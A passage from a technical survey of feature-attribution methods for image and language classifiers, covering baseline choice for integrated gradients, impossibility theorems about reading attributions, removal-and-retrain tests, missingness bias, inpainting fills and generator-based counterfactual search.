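| Baseline | A pixel is "absent" when it has | What gets little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Black | the value zero | dark areas |
| Mean | the average colour | areas close to that colour |
| Blurred copy | the blended colour of its surroundings | smooth areas, such as clear sky |
| Random noise | an arbitrary value | different pixels on each draw |
| Other real images | the value it has in those images | colours common in those images |

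A blurred baseline also keeps the rough layout of the picture, so the object may still be present, as with the blurred-out birds described earlier. Researchers have also tried a "maximum distance" baseline, in which each pixel takes the permitted value farthest from its own. No pixel's attribution is then multiplied by zero, but the baseline differs between photographs, so their attributions no longer share a reference point.

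Random or real baselines are usually averaged over several draws. For real images, the resulting method is expected gradients, which Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, write as

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\int \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')\,p_D(x')\,dx' \approx \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i\bigl(x,x^{(k)}\bigr),$$

where $p_D$ is the distribution of baselines and $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$ are draws from it. Much as marginal SHAP averages single-baseline attributions, expected gradients averages over many comparisons. In the small example, averaging over all four corners of the square gives each feature 0.375. The two shares add up to 0.75, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.25 over the corners.

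A path from a real baseline still passes through unrealistic inputs. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, with a faint dog showing through a faint kitchen. The path from a black baseline is arguably more natural, since every point on it is the same photograph at a different brightness.

### How much the baseline changes the score

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing the baseline while keeping the classifier and method fixed, using 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with a mean baseline and 0.304 with a blurred baseline.

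The score comes from two tests. The insertion test starts with the pixels removed and restores them in batches, highest attributions first. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order. If the highest attributions are on the pixels that the classifier relies on, its confidence should rise early in the insertion test and fall early in the deletion test. The score is the area under the confidence curve for insertion minus the area for deletion, so higher is better.

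This score has a baseline problem too, because a removed pixel still needs a value. The erasure itself can also lower the classifier's confidence, as it did with the freight car. Subtracting one area from the other is meant to cancel such distortions, but it does so only to the extent that they affect both tests equally. The replacement value may also favour attributions computed with a similar baseline. The jump from 0.156 to 0.304 therefore shows that the baseline matters a lot, but not that a blurred baseline reveals the classifier's behaviour twice as well.

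Kim and colleagues also report results from tests that don't remove pixels, such as how well the attributions stay inside a box people drew around the object. Cui and Fan point out that the box test has a different weakness, because it assumes that the classifier works as it should. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a correct attribution would fall outside the box and score badly.

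The same comparison included two variants that don't follow the straight line from baseline to input. Guided integrated gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, and the researchers' own spectral method adds the image's coarse structure before its fine detail.

| Method | Zero | Mean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
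| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each method does best with a different baseline. With a zero baseline, the spectral method scores more than twice as high as ordinary integrated gradients, but with a blurred baseline it leads by only 0.01. Kim and colleagues reasonably read the table as evidence that their method is robust to the choice of baseline. The table also suggests that a good part of the method's advantage in their main experiments, where both methods use a zero baseline, comes from handling that baseline better.

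### Paths that stay near realistic inputs

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. For any smooth path $\gamma$ with $\gamma(0)=x'$ and $\gamma(1)=x$, the attribution is

$$A_i(\gamma)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(\alpha)\bigr)\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Completeness holds for every such path, so it is no basis for choosing between them. In the example $f=(1-x_1)x_2$, one kind of path starts from $(1,0)$ and changes one feature at a time. The output stays at 0 until both features have changed, so whichever changes last gets all the attribution. The straight line gives each feature ½. The path makes no difference when a model only adds up separate effects of its features, but neural networks rarely do that.

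Some researchers have therefore looked for paths on which the intermediate images resemble real ones. One approach starts from a heavily blurred copy and gradually sharpens it, so a feature counts as absent until it comes into focus. Kim and colleagues observe that this tends to assign attribution to the object's outline. Another approach moves through the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder, either in a straight line or along a curve that follows the shape of the learned data, and the autoencoder turns the code at each step into an image. Other versions use a diffusion model, and a feature counts as absent at a given step if the model has not yet generated it.

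Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) point out in *FRInGe* that an attribution from such a curved path depends on the generator as well as the classifier. If the generator always draws glasses and wrinkles together, the path never includes a face that has one without the other, so the attribution can't reflect how the classifier would treat such a face.

So far the extra model has done little to improve the insertion and deletion score. Kim and colleagues tested both autoencoder paths on three data sets with three classifiers each. The straight path through the codes beat ordinary integrated gradients in three of the nine cases and the curved path beat it in two, never by much more than 0.01. The blur path, which needs no generator, beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine, often by a wide margin. Kim and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and realism may not improve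 a path's score on a test that erases pixels. Still, these results give no reason to think that a generator's path is more faithful just because its images look better.

### Is there a best baseline?

Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline as part of the question, since choosing one answers "Compared to what?" They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions. On this view, the attributions $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ in the small example are both correct, because they answer different questions. A radiologist might want to compare a scan with a healthy one, while an engineer looking for a faulty sensor might want to compare it with a blank one.

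Others think some baselines are better than others, and Cui and Fan argue that the right one is all zeros. They compare the baseline to the road, against which people measure a car's speed without saying so. They argue that people and models both understand a picture through pixel values, for which the natural starting point is 0. But they also note that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a completely black image, so a zero input doesn't produce a zero output. The meaning of zero also depends on how the data are coded. Many programs subtract the average from each feature before the model receives it, so zero then represents an average value rather than darkness or nothing.

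Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, define neutrality by the model's output instead. They argue that a baseline should be an input for which the output favours no class, so it must lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier's decision switches from one class to another. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and selects the best one for each input. They want the sign of an attribution to be easy to interpret. For example, if a brain scan shows a larger hippocampus, a doctor should be able to tell from the sign whether that pushed the classifier towards "healthy" or "Alzheimer's".

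However, neutrality alone doesn't determine the baseline. Suppose the small model outputs "yes" when $(1-x_1)x_2$ exceeds 0.5. Both $(0,\,0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,1)$ lie on the boundary. For the input $(0,1)$, $x_2$ gets all the credit if the baseline is the first point, and $x_1$ gets it all if the baseline is the second. We need a further rule to choose the baseline, such as taking the nearest boundary point, which here would split the credit equally. That rule is again a choice about what to compare the input with. Morasso and colleagues tested their algorithm on synthetic data, so it is unclear how well it would work on photographs.

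Martino and Tschiatschek go further and drop the baseline image. They define "no information" as an output that gives every class the same probability, and change the input step by step until the classifier's output approaches that state. This defines a neutral output, but many different images could produce such an output, and the one the procedure reaches depends on its rules for taking steps, which include a preference for smooth changes to the image.

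Tran and colleagues use several baselines and give more weight to those whose attributions identify a small set of pixels that, when removed, sharply lower the classifier's score. With six baselines and seven classifiers, this weighting improved the deletion score by 19% to 36% over equal weights. The weights were chosen for nearly the same property that the deletion score measures, so the improvement is weak evidence that the attributions describe the classifier better.

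None of the proposed baselines is best for every purpose. Each proposal adds a criterion that people with different questions could reasonably reject. Morasso and colleagues themselves cite earlier work by Sturmfels and colleagues, who compared zero, noise, blurred and maximum-distance baselines and found no best choice among them. Some baselines may still be clearly bad for a given purpose. For example, a black baseline is a bad choice for someone who wants to know whether a classifier uses dark fur.

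### An attribution can fit opposite behaviours

Even with an agreed baseline, it is unclear what a user may conclude from an attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences are unsafe for a large family of methods: that a positive attribution means raising the feature would raise the output, and that a zero attribution means the feature doesn't matter.

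The family consists of the methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, for a baseline distribution $\mu$, means that the attributions $\Phi_j$ satisfy

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

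The question is how the output changes when one feature moves by at most $\delta$ from its present value while the others stay fixed. The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and that some of the baseline lies outside this small neighbourhood. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour.

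A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the input be $x=1$ and the baseline $x=0$, so that completeness fixes the attribution at $f(1)-f(0)$. Model A is $f(x)=x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.2 at $x=0.8$, then falls along the line $2-x$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both get an attribution of 1. But increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

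We can change the slope of B between 0 and 0.8 as long as the line still ends at 1.2. This changes the output at the baseline, and therefore the attribution, but not the behaviour near the input. So any local behaviour can occur with any attribution. By linearity, the same holds for many features, since we can build such a function for each feature and add them up.

### What "random guessing" means

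Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attribution and must decide between "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The user's rule has a specificity, which is its lowest chance of being right over all the rising models, and a sensitivity, which is its lowest chance of being right over all the falling ones. Suppose the rule answers "falls" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 1. Since A and B have the same attribution, the rule is right about A with probability $1-p$ and about B with probability $p$. The specificity is therefore at most $1-p$ and the sensitivity at most $p$, which gives

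$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone can reach the limit without looking at the model, either by tossing a coin, which gets 0.5 for both, or by always answering "falls", which gets 0 and 1.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't mean that attributions have the wrong sign half the time in the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average case for the simple models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution differed from the sign of the slope at $x=1$ between 25% and 50% of the time, which is better than a coin toss but poor for models with a single feature.

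The gradient at the input, which integrated gradients was meant to improve on, does better at this task. For small enough changes to a feature, it always shows whether the output responds. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP can fail even for such small changes, because their attributions also depend on how the model behaves far from the input, near the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a 2021 study by Ruishan Liu and colleagues on which rules for admitting patients to cancer trials affect the results. Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect. The theorem doesn't strictly apply if a rule is either in force or not, because the proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values, but the inference can still be wrong. Suppose the result is 1 when exactly one of two rules is in force and 0 otherwise. With both in force,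 each rule has a Shapley value of $\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(0-1)=0$, although dropping either one changes the result from 0 to 1.

### Experiments on eight data sets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better than the worst case. They used five tabular data sets, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three data sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each data set and picked 20 test examples. For each feature they examined, they made 20 copies of the example in which only that feature changed, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They ran the network on these copies to determine the true answers to two questions, whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature.

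They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On the images, every method was close to random guessing.

This is good evidence against a common way of reading attributions. It is weaker evidence against integrated gradients itself, because the method does not measure the effect of small changes near the input. The image results also concern single pixels rather than whole regions, and changing one pixel slightly may hardly affect a classifier.

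### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a model ignores a feature, for example, one can try random values of that feature and look for a change in the output. They prove that this works if the model's output can't change too abruptly. Let $L$ be the largest change in output per unit of change in the feature, and $\varepsilon$ the smallest effect worth finding. With $n$ tries within a range $\delta$, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

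$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five tries are enough to find the effect at least 92% of the time. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 tries. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features, because a random try has to come close to the right value in all of them.

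A colour photograph of ordinary size contains more than 100,000 numbers, far too many to test by changing them at random. Most random changes would only add noise, which cannot put glasses on a face. To test the effect of glasses, somebody has to supply a picture of the same face with glasses. Direct queries therefore avoid the problem of interpreting attributions, but they bring back the editing error.

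This theorem concerns what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Later writers have sometimes misreported it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. Others describe it as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but integrated gradients has both.

### Correlated features and retrained models

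The second of those descriptions comes from *The Attribution Impossibility*, in which Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different theorem, about ranking features by importance. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. They want a ranking to be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. A stable ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, and this sense of completeness is unrelated to attributions adding up.

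Suppose two features are correlated, and the first gets more credit in one trained model while the second gets more in another. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models. In the two-box form, for example, marginal SHAP ranks the boxes in opposite orders for a model that uses only the first box and a model that uses only the second.

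The theorem assumes that the models disagree, so its practical importance depends on how often they do. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed. In 68% of the data sets, at least one pair of features changed order more than 10% of the time. In a breast-cancer data set, the rate for one pair reached 48%, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. They propose averaging the attributions over about 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order is unclear. The averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the specific model that a bank uses to assess its applicants.

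The ranking is perfectly reproducible for that one model, and the theorem of Caraker and colleagues gives no reason to doubt it. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not rule out learning how a model behaves near an input if the user knows that the model is simple or can run it on further inputs. Neither theorem limits a direct comparison of the model's outputs for two particular inputs, such as a face with and without glasses.

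## Removal experiments: how distribution shift affects explanations

A common way to test an attribution is to remove the pixels or words it ranks highest and see whether the model's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that a fall is ambiguous, because the removal may have destroyed information the model needs, or the altered input may be too unlike the training data for the model to handle.

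They showed how large the difference can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, classified 76.68% of the untouched photographs correctly but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New copies of the network trained on photographs altered in the same way classified 63.53% correctly. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the altered photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on photographs like these.

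### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called remove-and-retrain. For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch on the modified dataset. If the method ranked informative pixels highest, these networks should do badly. By this standard, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image did much better.

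As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, this test measures the accuracy of retrained networks, not of the network that the attributions describe. Suppose $f$ reads only the first box of the two-box loan form, and the second box always matches the first. If an investigator blanks the first box and retrains, the new model learns to read the second and loses no accuracy. The test then counts the first box as unimportant, although it is the only box $f$ uses. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem with redundant features and suggest removing more and more of them until accuracy drops sharply.

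Their own synthetic example has a similar difficulty. Each record has 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

and the label depends on the sign of $z$. Only four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features contain any of the signal $z$. When the researchers removed the other 12 first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining but held steady with it. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a terrible ranking. However, all 16 features share the noise $\eta$, and a fitted linear model will generally use the 12 to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model does depend on those 12 features, so the fall in its accuracy is real. Retraining measures which features are needed to predict the label, which is a question about the data.

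Scores after retraining also depend on the shape of the removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using a model to choose the pixels. Retrained networks scored 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle. Attribution maps that mark solid blocks therefore have an advantage. Song and colleagues also found that blurring existing attribution maps, which cannot add information about the network, improved the maps' scores in 76 of 81 comparisons.

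The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If an attribution method removes the pixels of a bird, the retrained network can learn to recognise a bird-shaped hole. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this by fine-tuning one copy of the model on images with random parts missing, then using that copy to test every attribution method. They checked their approach on attribution maps with increasing amounts of added noise, assuming that noisier maps are worse. On one set of small images, remove-and-retrain ranked a series of these maps almost exactly backwards, with a correlation of 0.99, where −1 would have meant a perfect ranking. F-Fidelity scored −0.60 on the same maps and −1.00 on a second set of images. Fine-tuning still changes the model, so these tests give evidence about a model similar to $f$ rather than $f$ itself.

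### What a fixed model's output on unfamiliar inputs shows

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the ambiguity disappears when the question is about one fixed model. If replacing certain features and leaving everything else alone changes the output, then the replacement caused the change. Asking what the model would have done if it had seen such inputs in training is asking about a different model.

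Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs are a problem because the resulting explanations don't match what readers expect. Someone who hears that a word was "important" to a model expects to learn how training led the model to treat that word as evidence. But when an input is unlike any in training, the output depends less on the training data than on the model's random initial weights and on design choices such as the training settings. An explanation based on such outputs partly reflects these other factors, and most readers would not know it. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

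Their clearest example is a version of BERT, an early language model, trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the investigator replaces the word with MASK, a special token that stands for a hidden word. Since the input has only one word, every explanation compares the model's output with the same number, $f(\text{MASK})$. The sentiment data never contained MASK, so the model could not learn from them what to output for it.

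Suppose two copies of this model differ only in their random seed. Both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives MASK 0.50 and the other 0.90. The word's importance is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both treat every real word the same way.

The argument depends on a claim about what readers expect, which Hase and colleagues find plausible but did not test with a survey. In some cases, people want to know how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. For example, an engineer who expects dirt on a camera lens should care what the classifier does with a dark patch, whatever caused that behaviour. The argument applies to the more common case in which an investigator uses an artificial input to learn how the model handles ordinary ones. A model can also be designed to behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones.

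### Training on altered inputs

Hase and colleagues propose making altered inputs familiar to the model during training. They add a second copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens (words or parts of words) removed at random, and keep the original label. The model being explained is then the same one that does the task, which avoids the main problem with remove-and-retrain. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six data sets. But the method requires training the model, so an auditor examining another company's finished model cannot use it.

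They also compared five ways of removing words from a model that had been trained normally:

- telling the model's attention mechanism to ignore them
- replacing them with MASK
- deleting them and closing the gap
- replacing their internal representation with zeros
- having a language model suggest replacements and averaging the outputs

For this comparison they trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, ten times on each of two data sets, one of film reviews and one of sentence pairs. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text was more familiar to the model.

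Ignoring the words or replacing them with MASK worked best. On the film reviews, zeros scored up to 10.45 points lower than MASK with BERT, and deletion scored up to 4.72 points lower than ignoring the words with RoBERTa. The generated replacements regularly scored more than 10 points below the best method, although they should produce the most natural text. Accuracy may be a poor measure of familiarity here, because the low score could come from the meaning that the generator added. If a language model replaces "dull" with "charming", the new review is ordinary text, but the old label no longer fits.

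Training on altered inputs nearly erased the differences between the four methods that need less computation, and improved accuracy on altered text by up to 22.9 points. It also changed how important the selected words appeared. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, removing the words chosen by the best search method lowered a normal model's confidence by an average of 73 points, compared with 48 for a model trained on altered inputs. Hase and colleagues attribute such gaps to unfamiliar inputs, which can easily push a model's confidence to an extreme. Some of the gap may also reflect a real change in the model, because training with most words missing could teach it to rely on more words.

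### Missingness bias

Removing parts of an image can push a classifier's errors toward particular classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They cut ImageNet photographs into small squares and blacked some of them out. With half the squares blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black, because it was responding to the pattern they made.

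Agarwal and Nguyen found the same effect with greyed-out regions. They examined 100,000 partly grey images made by LIME, a popular method that hides random regions of a picture and estimates each region's effect from the model's outputs. A classifier assigned about a fifth of these images to three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom).

Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. Explanations of the same prediction made with two different colours agreed hardly more than random explanations did. They then removed the top-ranked regions. This changed ResNet-50's prediction no faster than removing regions ranked highest by a random explanation, or by one made for a different network.

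They had more success with a vision transformer, a network that splits a picture into squares and turns each into a token. It can run on any subset of the tokens, so they left out the tokens for the squares they wanted to remove. The predictions no longer drifted towards mazes, and when they changed, they usually changed to something related, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. LIME's explanation of the transformer also clearly beat the random one, and the transformer's explanations could not vary with the fill colour because nothing was filled in. Training ResNet-50 with half the squares missing also solved most of the problem, but the explanations were then of a new network.

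More recent work suggests that leaving tokens out doesn't always help. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a larger vision transformer on medical images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions, and a tree-based model on tables of patient data. The transformer correctly reported a tumour in one brain scan, but its prediction changed to "healthy" when they blacked out other parts of the picture and left the tumour visible. They measured this bias over a whole data set by comparing how often the model predicted each class before and after the removal. On one set of scans, the difference was 0.170 with black squares. Making the transformer ignore those squares reduced it only to 0.150, while filling them with the average colour reduced it to 0.097. The tree-based model has built-in support for missing values, but using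 it made the bias worse on two data sets.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the model. If $z$ is the list of class scores for an altered input, they replace it with $Wz + b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction for the unaltered input. This correction reduced the difference on those scans to about 0.009, and it often worked better than retraining the whole model.

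The correction takes little compute and needs only the model's scores, but its target is questionable. When the missing squares happen to cover the tumour, training still rewards the answer "tumour". The corrected model may therefore predict the right overall number of tumours without responding properly to what remains in each scan. And unless people also use the corrected model to make decisions, the explanation again describes a different model from the one in use.

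### Filling the gap with a generative model

Investigators who can't change the model can try to make the altered picture look ordinary. Chang and colleagues' attribution method searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the classifier confident when a generative model repaints the rest. The search gives each pixel a probability of being kept, draws many random selections, fills the gaps with the generator, and adjusts the probabilities according to the classifier's response.

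Chang and colleagues scored the results on 50,000 ImageNet photographs by cropping each one to a box around the selected pixels. A low score means the box is small and the classifier still recognises the crop. The method scored −0.021 with their strongest generator, 0.766 with blur and 0.836 with the average colour. The generator did slightly worse than blur or the average colour at matching human-drawn boxes around the objects. They expected this, because the method selects only a few pixels and the human-drawn boxes are usually large.

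Agarwal and Nguyen put an inpainter of the same kind into three existing attribution methods and tested them on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. One method slides a patch across the picture and records how much the classifier's output changes. When the patch was entirely outside the object, the probability of the correct class still changed by 0.09 on average with a large grey patch, but by only 0.04 with inpainting. Inpainting also improved the score of LIME, another of the three methods, on the deletion test from 0.136 to 0.117, where lower is better. This test sets pixels to zero, so the improvement was not merely due to the method and the test using the same kind of fill.

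The results for the 1,000 bird photographs mentioned earlier are less tidy once the other fills are set beside blur. The classifier recognised 92.3% of the original birds, and the following shares after each kind of fill:

| What replaced the bird | Still recognised |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting removed the birds more thoroughly than blur or grey. But random noise produced the lowest recognition rate, and a picture with a bird-shaped patch of noise is very different from the images a classifier is trained on. A low recognition rate can therefore mean either that the bird is gone or that the unusual input made the classifier fail, the ambiguity Hooker and colleagues described.

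### When the fill restores the evidence

An inpainter trained to produce plausible pictures often restores what the investigator removed. In Agarwal and Nguyen's freight-car photograph, the inpainter redrew the covered part of the car, which probably helps explain why the classifier's confidence fell less than with a grey patch.

Chang and colleagues treated this ability as a strength of the generator. They removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs and found that the classifier gave the correct class a higher probability after a generative fill than after blur, noise or the average colour. This is a reasonable test of how well a generator repairs accidental damage. But a generator that recovers an object well from scattered pixels will also recover it when the investigator removed the object's pixels on purpose.

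Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "freight car" if the image shows wheels and 0 otherwise. Covering the wheels with grey lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the wheels get an importance of 1. If an inpainter fills the covered area instead and redraws the wheels nine times out of ten, the average output is 0.9 and the importance is 0.1. The classifier depends entirely on the wheels in both cases. The second importance is low because wheels are easy to predict from the rest of a freight car.

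The 0.1 describes how much an observer would lose by not seeing the wheels, so people who favour conditional SHAP could defend it as the right answer to their question. It doesn't show whether the classifier uses wheels. Testing that requires a picture of a freight car without wheels, and such pictures are so rare in the training data that a realistic generator will tend not to make one.

The opposite error can occur when the investigator keeps the object and replaces the background. When Agarwal and Nguyen did this with 50 bird photographs, the inpainter painted feathers and beaks into the background, apparently because the bird was the only context it had. Chang and colleagues' search also keeps part of the picture and repaints the rest. If the generator extends a few goose pixels into more goose, the classifier may stay confident because of what the generator painted, and the search will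 identify those few pixels as sufficient. Chang and colleagues accept that their method can be only as good as its generator, and they expected it to improve as generators did. Better generators should paint fewer stray beaks, but they may complete objects such as freight cars even more reliably.

### Tests on current models

Older removal methods are still in use. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a study of attribution in image-and-text models, blurs the selected image regions and replaces question words with a padding token. *DMDIntel* (2026) tests attributions for language models by replacing the top-ranked tokens with spaces. Today's models are less fragile than ResNet-50 was in 2018, but the choice of replacement can still determine the conclusion.

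Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, give the clearest recent example. They asked open vision-language models whether a certain object was in a picture, using only pictures that contained it. They then removed the object by blacking out its exact silhouette, blacking out a box around it, or having Google's Gemini 3 replace it with an unrelated object. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for four of the models.

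| Model | Original | Black silhouette | Black box | Replaced object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Removing the object lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's "yes" rate by 6 or 61 points, depending on the removal method. The method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3-VL-8B was the most likely of the four to answer that the missing object was there when the object was covered with a black box, but the least likely when it was replaced.

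Lan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the surrounding scene. This is probably part of the explanation, but each removal method also leaves different evidence in the image. A black silhouette of a baseball glove keeps the glove's shape, so "yes" is a reasonable answer. The box hides the shape along with some of the surroundings. The generated replacement also hides the shape, but it adds a new object, which is positive evidence for "no". The three columns therefore measure responses to three different changes, and none isolates the effect of the object's absence.

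The same study shows that leaving out tokens does not always remove the information they carried. Discarding 75% of the image tokens at random reduced the accuracy of two of the models by only about 3%. Lan and colleagues discarded them after the part of the model that processes the image, when each token may already contain information from its neighbours. Jain and colleagues avoided this by dropping tokens at the start.

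Newer image generators can remove whole objects with few visible traces. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used Google's Nano Banana 2 to make 1,306 altered versions of 307 scenes, each with one object or group of objects missing. They measured how much each removal changed the descriptions written by 19 vision-language models and by people. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while the models matched people in 57% to 65%. The models gave more weight than people did to large objects and less to human figures.

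People and models described the same altered pictures, so a flaw in the fill could create this gap only if it affected them differently. Wen and colleagues also had 14 people check that the objects were gone, and they report that inpainting artefacts do not explain the gap. Their design is less vulnerable to a bad fill than one that examines only a model's output. It is less informative about how much an object matters to one model in absolute terms, since that still depends on what the generator painted in the object's place.

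In *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), researchers erased written text from photographs to study how vision-language models read it. They filled the gaps using either of two inpainters or blur, and all three methods gave similar results. As a control, they filled random boxes elsewhere in the same pictures, matched to the text regions in number, size and shape. This changed the models' reading performance by only 0.1 percentage points. If the fill itself had impaired reading, the random boxes should have impaired it too. Other removal studies could adopt this simple control, but it can't detect whether a fill has removed a sign along with the writing on it.

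## Image edits found by search: the classifier's features or the generator's

The search for a counterfactual explanation starts from the label that the investigator wants, such as "smiling" for a face that $f$ labels "not smiling". The algorithm looks for a picture $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,L\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr)+d(x,x'),$$

where $L$ is large as long as $f$'s output is far from the wanted label $y'$, $d$ is the distance between the new picture and the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

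### Why the search needs a generator

The simplest search changes the pixels directly. It computes the gradient of $f$'s output with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that pushes the output toward a different label, and repeats until the label flips. The result is usually an adversarial example, which looks the same as the original.

For example, suppose $f$ adds up 150,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Move every value by 0.004, about one step on a screen's 256-step brightness scale, in whichever direction raises the score. The score rises by $150{,}000\times0.01\times0.004=6$. A visible smile that moves 2,000 values by 0.3, also in the directions that raise the score, has the same effect. But the squared distance from the original is 2.4 for the invisible change and 180 for the smile, so a search for the smallest change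 would find the invisible one.

The invisible change reveals something true about the classifier, but nobody can see or name what changed. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, describe the common remedy, which is to put a generator $g$ in front of the classifier and search over the generator's internal code $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$L\bigl(f(g(z)),y'\bigr)+\lambda\,d\bigl(g(z_0),g(z)\bigr).$$

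Here $z_0$ is the code of the original picture. DiVE, a method that Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, works in this way:

1. An encoder turns the photograph into a code of 128 numbers.
2. The generator turns the code back into a picture, and $f$ classifies it.
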